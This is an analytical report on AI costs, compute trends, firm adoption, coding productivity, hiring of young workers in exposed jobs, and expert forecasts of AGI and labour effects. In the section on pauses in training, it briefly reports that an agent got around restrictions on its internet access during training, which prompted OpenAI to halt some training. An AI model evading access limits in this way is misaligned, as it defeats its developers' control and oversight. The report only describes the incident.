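Epoch AI accepts much of this but doubts that the cost will last, since the price of a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. It also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis and, in another study, a better training method more than doubled the slope. Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its reply, however. Small models that imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on tests, and there may be a size below which a model cannot work well on its own.

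Ord seems right about the first users of a new capability, and Epoch AI seems right about most later users. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can rebuild an economic model's website at a cost of $50,000. If a person would do the job for $1,000, the AI's price has to fall 50-fold before it is competitive. How long that takes depends heavily on which price trend applies.

| Price trend | Yearly fall | Wait for a 50-fold fall |
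|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | 7.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | 5-fold | 2.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper end | 10-fold | 1.7 years |
| Roodman | 13-fold | 1.5 years |

(Waits calculated. The first row assumes that AI keeps using the same number of tokens.)

High initial prices therefore give workers some warning, though it may be only a year or two. A fast fall in price can also cause many tasks to be automated at around the same time. Suppose AI can already do a range of tasks at prices between one and 100 times the cost of a person. If prices fall 13-fold a year, all of these tasks will cost no more than a person within 22 months, compared with nine years at Zhu's rate.

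### What could end the growth in inputs

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Spending rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, which together produce about the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports. If training budgets stopped growing, better chips would still add 49 percent a year. The index would then gain about 8 points a year if algorithms improved threefold a year, and about 11 if they improved sixtyfold, assuming that it rises with the logarithm of compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. This rough calculation is probably too optimistic because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

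Spending cannot grow at its present pace for long. Epoch AI reports on its *Publications* page that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending alone to about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly 8 percent of American GDP. The limit may not be close, however. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the first obstacle.

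The supply of chips may become a limit sooner. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips will double each year. At that rate, a share of 1 percent would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. Companies could train for longer instead, but Epoch AI researchers do not expect them to, because companies want to release products quickly and can use better chips and algorithms if they start later.

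How fast a chip can run a model depends on memory as well as raw computing speed, because the chip has to fetch the model's data before it can calculate with it. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A memory shortage could reverse this pattern, but these figures show no sign of one so far.

Electricity supply is slower to expand. The largest data centres use almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. The biggest one known, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would grow a little over twofold a year, so companies will have to spread large training runs over several sites to keep up the fivefold trend.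 The economist DeLong, in *"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, says the constraints on AI are chip factories, power grids and company profits. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the present trends to continue through 2030.

Companies can also choose to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August over safety concerns and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI halted other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Still, by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, a two-month halt would reduce the gain by a little over two points. A pause would have to last much longer, and include most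 of the leading companies, to change the trend.

A slowdown at the frontier would delay the automation of tasks that AI cannot yet do. It would protect workers much less if AI can already do their tasks but costs more than their wages. Cheaper chips and more efficient small models could still bring that cost below their wages, even if nobody trained a more capable model.

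## What firms have adopted and what has happened to workers

AI that does a task more cheaply than a person doesn't change anyone's pay until firms use it. Using it then has to change how much firms produce, and that change in output has to affect how many people they hire or the wages they offer. So far, the measured effects have become smaller at each of these steps.

### How many firms use AI

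The main American source on firms' use of AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms whether they used it in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI use "in producing goods or services". It now covers use "in any business function", so a firm that only drafts emails with a chatbot can answer yes.

Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that 3.7 percent of firms were using AI in September 2023, based on the old survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts the share at about 9 percent in June 2025 on the same question. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026, based on a broader question. The writer Dror Poleg charts the two questions separately and warns against joining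 the two series, which would make adoption appear to have doubled in half a year.

An exponential curve, a logistic curve and a straight line can all fit the two figures from the old question, but they diverge when extended from 18 percent, the share of firms using AI around December 2025.

| Assumed path | Share of firms in May 2026 | Time from December 2025 until half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
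| Exponential | 22% | 2 years |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100% | 22% | 3 years |
| Straight line | 19% | 10 to 11 years |

(Calculated from the rise between September 2023 and June 2025.)

The actual figures stayed between 17 and 20 percent, so the straight line was the most accurate, though five months is too short for this to be more than weak evidence. The broader question counts up to twice as many firms, so the straight line should perhaps be twice as steep, which would put it at almost 21 percent. Firms expected adoption to reach 20 to 23 percent within six months, and their expectations at the start of 2025 had been accurate.

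A yes-or-no question also can't measure how much a firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three business functions or fewer. Such a firm could give AI ten times as much work without changing the Census figure. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the 18 percent of firms that used it employed 32 percent of workers.

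*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey that asked about AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was also unchanged, at 37 percent.

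Scaling agents somewhere in an organisation is also a fairly undemanding standard for adoption. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 12 percent of the survey's 1,719 respondents were scaling agents in IT, the most common function, and 3 percent in manufacturing.

### More code, but few extra products

Software companies adopted AI early and keep detailed records, so researchers can follow the gains from one stage of production to the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to complete twice as many *pull requests* within a year. Pull requests are packages of code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the main program. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms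 could expect.

By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

Some of this growth may have had other causes. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. This comparison puts the gain from AI at 46 percent by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

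The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check on average.

AI took over much of the code review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less closely, leaving written comments on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, but this coarse check would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more.

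At one company, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. A firm's use of AI can therefore grow exponentially without comparable growth in its output.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

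| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The table slightly overstates the contrast between commits and releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases excludes the most autonomous agents because they cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140 percent and releases by about 30 percent.

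Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links. People still have to review, test and polish software before users get it, and AI had not made them much faster at these tasks. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that AI produces and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

With an elasticity that low, writing even more code adds little to output. Suppose that writing code and preparing it for release are equally important. By the formula from the furniture example, twice as much code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. After the amount of code has doubled, better coding tools therefore add little until AI can also prepare code for release, as it had begun to do with code review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

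Software that does reach the market may go unused. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had increased since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them.

These effects are nevertheless larger than earlier ones. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised quarterly code output by only 3.6 percent. The two studies measure output differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the newer agents raise output much more than the earlier tools that completed a programmer's lines.

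Reviewers and testers become more valuable when their work limits how fast software gets finished. But if customers don't want much more software, a company that can write it with fewer people has less reason to hire beginners, who often start with the simplest coding.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on hiring. It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups according to how far language models could do their tasks.

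Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 11 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in the three least exposed groups rose by 10 percent. The most exposed occupations therefore have 19 percent fewer young workers than they would have had if their employment had grown as fast as in the least exposed groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, against 6 percent for the whole sample.

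The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because those already in them left or lost their jobs more often than before. The strongest reason to suspect AI is that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

If AI is the cause, its effect has so far grown steadily. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, after 32 months, and 19 percent in June 2026, 11 months later. It widened by nearly 0.5 percentage points a month in the first period and by less than 0.4 in the second. Over much of the second period, the best project completion rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to about 16 percent.

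Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they describe a pattern and do not prove its cause. Young people in exposed occupations are more likely to have degrees, and graduates may have had other troubles, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from 18 percentage points to 9. But that adjustment may also remove part of the real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

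The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, at 2 percentage points compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the whole country, though it may be about right for private-sector office work.

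### Remote work as a rival explanation

Exposed jobs are also jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains most of the decline in junior hiring. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder at a distance, so firms that work remotely may prefer experienced people.

Lambert and Schindler use 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measure the share of new hires who are junior, which can fall even if total employment does not. They compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI or remote work with less exposed ones, before and after each spread.

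Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall in the junior share of about five percentage points by 2025. When both are in the same equation, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often so much that it could be due to chance. Remote work would have switched about one in twenty new hires from junior to senior among financial analysts, compared with carpenters.

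The junior share of new hires is now 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to Fortune (2026). It was already about 5 points down when ChatGPT came out (Deming 2026, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*), so AI cannot have caused that part of the decline.

Other researchers also point to remote work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis which found that remote work, but not AI, helped to explain rising unemployment among young graduates. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask of new workers' pay, hours and employment. He found lower pay in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

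When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the decline in the most exposed occupations shrank only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They suspect the two studies disagree because one uses payroll records and the other uses résumés and job advertisements.

The disagreement will be hard to settle because the two kinds of exposure have a correlation of 0.77. Few occupations are highly exposed to one and not the other, so small differences in the data can change which one appears to explain the decline. Remote work is the better explanation for how the decline began, but it is less convincing for the widening gap in 2025 and 2026, when firms had had years to get used to remote work and AI was still improving quickly. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out large effects of AI later.

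A weak job market also accounts for some of the trouble. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, after rising 1.6 percentage points. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs.

### Pay and hours

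Pay has changed much less than hiring. In the ADP records, base pay has grown at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear link with exposure. These figures exclude bonuses and company shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, so they may not capture some losses.

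Studies of other data give mixed results. Lambert and Schindler summarise two. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI adoption in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours, and found that two years after ChatGPT's release, adoption had had little effect on either. Azar and colleagues used American résumés and job advertisements, and found that average wages at exposed firms fell by 4.5 percent, and starting wages for junior jobs by 6.3 percent.

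The Danish evidence is stronger in one respect, because the surveys measured actual adoption instead of inferring it from occupations. The American result may partly reflect remote work, which Lambert and Schindler suspect is true of most studies that rely on exposure. But the Danish result covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before coding agents became common, so it is weak evidence about the AI systems of 2026.

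Online freelance markets should react sooner than salaried work, because clients agree on a new price for each project and have no employee to dismiss. The FII Institute's review *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) cites data from these markets as one sign of growing pressure on entry-level professional jobs. This is consistent with the ADP results, but it does not show whether, or by how much, freelancers' incomes have fallen.

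Prices alone would be a misleading measure of those incomes, because the average price of the remaining projects rises if clients give only the cheapest ones to AI. A researcher would need to follow everyone who used to work on a platform, including those who no longer find any projects.

The FII Institute also says that AI is reinforcing a long shift of income from labour to capital. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the labour share in American private business fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year between 1950 and 2023. The share would have to fall about 25 times as fast to cut average pay by a fifth within five years if output per person stayed flat. National statistics would show a change of that size fairly quickly, even allowing for later revisions.

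### What these data could detect

Much smaller changes could go unnoticed in national averages. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations when ChatGPT appeared. A 19 percent shortfall among those exposed young workers amounts to about 1 percent of all jobs. Even if every missing worker earned nothing, average pay across the workforce would fall by no more than about 1 percent, because young people usually earn less than average. Ordinary yearly changes in wages could easily hide a drop of that size.

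Government surveys can measure the affected group directly, but they are imprecise and slow. The American Community Survey's estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. In August 2026, the latest survey data available to Brynjolfsson and colleagues were from 2024. Their payroll data were about two months old but mainly cover larger firms, so they can't show whether young people found work at small ones.

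So far, firms have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off, which adds another delay. If a fifth of a firm's employees leave each year and it replaces none of them, a fifth of the jobs disappear in the first year and about two thirds within five, whereas layoffs could eliminate as many in a week. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

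Wages can take even longer to change because employers rarely cut salaries. Weaker demand for workers may reduce vacancies first and pay only later.

These data would give less warning if the losses compound. The missing jobs now amount to about 1 percent of the total. They would reach 20 percent in about 75 years if they kept growing at the pace of the past year, but in a little over four years if they doubled annually, passing 2 percent after one year and 4 percent after two. Payroll data would probably be enough to distinguish these paths within a year or two. If the losses were doubling, that would leave two or three years before they reached 20 percent.

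For that to happen, the losses would have to spread to older workers, since young people in exposed jobs are only about 6 percent of the sample. There is a slight hint of this among people aged 26 to 30. In the ADP sample that starts in 2021, their employment grew about 7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The gap almost disappears after allowing for education. In the sample that starts in 2018, the gap is 5 points and could be due to chance.

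Steady employment among people in their late twenties would be more reassuring than steady pay is. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are highest just before they fall, because the few tasks left to people are so valuable. Code reviewers could be in the same position, since a company needs them more as AI writes more code, until it trusts AI to review code too. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent.

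## What forecasters expect and how their forecasts have fared

Hiring data cover only the recent past, so any estimate for the 2030s has to rely on forecasts. Most AI forecasts predict either a test score or the date when machines will be able to do all human work. Fewer predict employment, and hardly any predict wages or the labour share. The projection to 2030 by Mertens and colleagues is typical in covering only what AI can do.

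### When machines could do all human work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 responses. The combined answers give a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

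The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert sees an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

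The experts put the chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, but only if panelists agree at some point this century. With a 20 percent chance that they don't, the overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which is in roughly 2057.

This is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' result. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, excuses a tenth of the tasks and allows the system to cost so much that no firm would save money by replacing workers with it. Such a system should therefore arrive before machines can do everything more cheaply than people, yet the experts expect it years later. Part of the reason may be that the panelists are predicting one another's answers. After criticism, the institute revised *Introducing LEAP* to make clear that some of its questions ask what other panelists will say, not how likely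 an event is. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her colleagues will take five more years to agree that it has arrived, should answer 2045.

Other forecasters expect AGI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on compute now fall in the 2030s. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a looser definition of AGI that requires only matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The poll is too small to be strong evidence. Still, if some researchers think AGI is here and others think it is decades away, they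 probably disagree about what the term means as well as about the pace of progress.

### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast date for this has never been close to the forecast date for every task, although it should be, since occupations consist of tasks.

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
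|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it.

One explanation is that firms take time to adopt new machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* interprets the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A delay of several decades is conceivable, since AT&T converted its last manual telephones only in 1978. But both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so this explanation works only if many respondents ignored it.

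The wording also differs in that only the task question asks people to assume that science will continue without major disruption. This probably couldn't produce a gap of 69 years unless respondents thought a disruption lasting decades was almost as likely as not, which seems too pessimistic to be the main reason.

The order of the questions may better explain why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before answering the occupation question, they estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

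Small changes in a question can shift forecasts by many years. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50 percent mark 34 years away. But this 17-year difference is only a quarter of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations.

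The statistical method may account for more of it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that producing a single date requires fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts averages the curves. Suppose that 52 percent of respondents are sure that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2050, while the rest are sure that it will take until 2200. The average passes 50 percent in 2050. If four in every hundred respondents switch from 2050 to 2200, the average doesn't pass 50 percent until 2200. So when many respondents think an event is very distant, a small change in opinion can move the combined date by decades. That would fit the swings in the occupation column.

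The most likely explanation seems to be that the questions led respondents to answer inconsistently and the averaging exaggerated the inconsistency. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about every occupation without first making them think about particular jobs. The answer matters a great deal for wages, which in Korinek and Suh's model collapse before machines can do everything. A date of 2042 would therefore be alarming if firms adopted the machines quickly, whereas by 2098 nearly everyone who works today will have retired.

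People's expectations about their own jobs show a similar gap. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* describes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, but only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their jobs. Claude users are not typical workers, and these answers need not conflict, since employers may still need people for the remaining tasks.

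### How a doubling time becomes a date

The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts by extending trends instead of polling experts. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the group's original model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much *effective compute* (compute adjusted for better algorithms) such an AI requires. The forecast date then depends on how soon a company will have that much.

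A simpler version leaves out compute and extends the time horizon directly:

years = (D / 12) × log₂(H / h)

where D is the doubling time in months, h is today's time horizon and H is the horizon that the milestone requires. The table starts from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026.

| Time horizon required | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
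|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a working month) | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.9 years |

(Illustrative calculation.)

The wait slightly more than doubles if we assume the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest, and quadruples if we assume the longest required horizon instead of the shortest. Nobody has measured the required horizon. An AI might need a horizon of many years on METR's tasks before it could replace an engineer, because those tasks are tidier than the engineer's ordinary work.

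A change in the doubling time can matter even more. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. A horizon of 100 working years is then 2.7 years away, instead of 4.9 with a constant doubling time. The horizon would become infinite after 3.6 years, because the doubling times add up to 4.3 / (1 − 0.9), or 43 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer, 100 working years is 9.5 years away. METR's tasks have become too easy to show the current doubling time, so its measurements cannot rule out either path.

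The AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier in its August update. But its milestone concerns one occupation at one company, so even a correct date would be weak evidence about wages elsewhere.

### Forecasts of jobs and pay

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked much more directly what will happen to workers. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Respondents forecast what they actually expected to happen, and also what would happen under each of three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030.

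In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while being at least as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

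The median economist expects growth of 2.5 percent a year, a little above official forecasts, and only a small decline in the labour force, in line with an ageing population. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs.

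That loss is serious but not sudden. If AI removed 3.5 of the 62 points and everyone else's pay stayed the same, average pay across the workforce, including those who left, would fall by about 6 percent over roughly 25 years. That is far less than a fall of a fifth within five years.

The calculation has to assume what happens to everyone else's pay, because the survey's four main results cover growth, productivity, participation and the distribution of wealth, but not wages or the labour share. Participation is also an incomplete measure of job loss, because it includes unemployed people who are looking for work.

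For the rapid scenario, the economists forecast surprisingly low growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 5.3 percent among the AI experts. Growth reaches 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within five years. The rapid scenario stops short of full automation, and economists who expect weak links to hold back growth, or adoption to be slow, could defend a low figure. But some respondents may have struggled to take the scenario literally. The economists were also very uncertain, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent.

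The sample is another reason for some caution, because only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than the ones invited, though reweighting them by experience and region changed little.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about when it will arrive.

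*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) gives Cunningham's view some support. It compares American adults with Anthropic's staff. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about as strong in one group as in the other. Anthropic's staff therefore seem to differ from other people mostly in what they expect of the technology. This finding and that of Karger and colleagues can both be right, because Sacher and colleagues compare an AI company with the public, while most of the disagreement Karger and colleagues measured was between members of the same group.

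Business executives expect much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, they expect it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average and cut employment by 0.7 percent. At that pace, AI would take more than 80 years to eliminate a fifth of jobs. Employees instead expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. Neither group was considering firms that do not exist yet, or the chance that a competitor using AI will put their own firm out of business.

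At the other extreme, Karger and colleagues cite Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Unemployment of 20 percent would nearly meet the test for a sudden fall even if nobody's wages dropped.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that an international panel of 272 experts estimated a more than 10 percent chance that inequality and unemployment from AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective countermeasures. But the panel's definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion. That threshold is less than 1 percent of what American workers earn in a year, so a catastrophe in this sense could leave average pay almost unchanged.

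### The record on capability

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the task length at that success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

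The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for a horizon of eight hours at 80 percent success. Starting from 3.1 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030 even if it doubled only about every three years. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in less than a year. The superforecasters' date of 2028 also implies a sharp slowdown. One result from a test that has become too easy is limited evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found the same bias elsewhere, and concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

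AI Impacts' respondents have also moved towards earlier dates. In 2016 they expected machines that could do every task in 45 years, and by the end of 2024, only eight years later, they expected them in 18. The revision does not prove that the earlier date was wrong, because the event has not happened. AI Impacts also widened its sample in 2023, recruiting from six conferences and journals instead of two, but found that the new respondents held similar views to the others.

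Forecasts for specific tasks, by contrast, have mostly moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15, so researchers' growing confidence about AI in general did not come from seeing each milestone arrive early. They may have found those tasks harder than they expected, or raised their standards for what counts as success.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that three of the project's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. These changes are more informative than a shift in a survey's median, which can happen because different people answered. They suggest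 that the researchers came to think the scenario was too fast, and that progress in 2026 then made up some of the difference.

### The record on jobs

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. This became the most famous forecast of job losses, although they did not predict how many jobs would be lost. Many readers took the estimate to mean that nearly half of all jobs would soon disappear, but American employment grew over the following decade.

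Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations technology could automate, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs firms would automate. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, then an algorithm extended those judgements to 702 occupations based on how much dexterity, originality, social skill and similar abilities each required. Karger and colleagues still describe the framework as the standard baseline for which occupations are exposed to computerisation.

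The growth in employment therefore does not refute their estimate. Their list is still open to criticism as a prediction about capability, because they rated creative and social work as relatively safe, and language models have since become good at writing and conversation. Rating whole occupations also hides how much the tasks within them vary.

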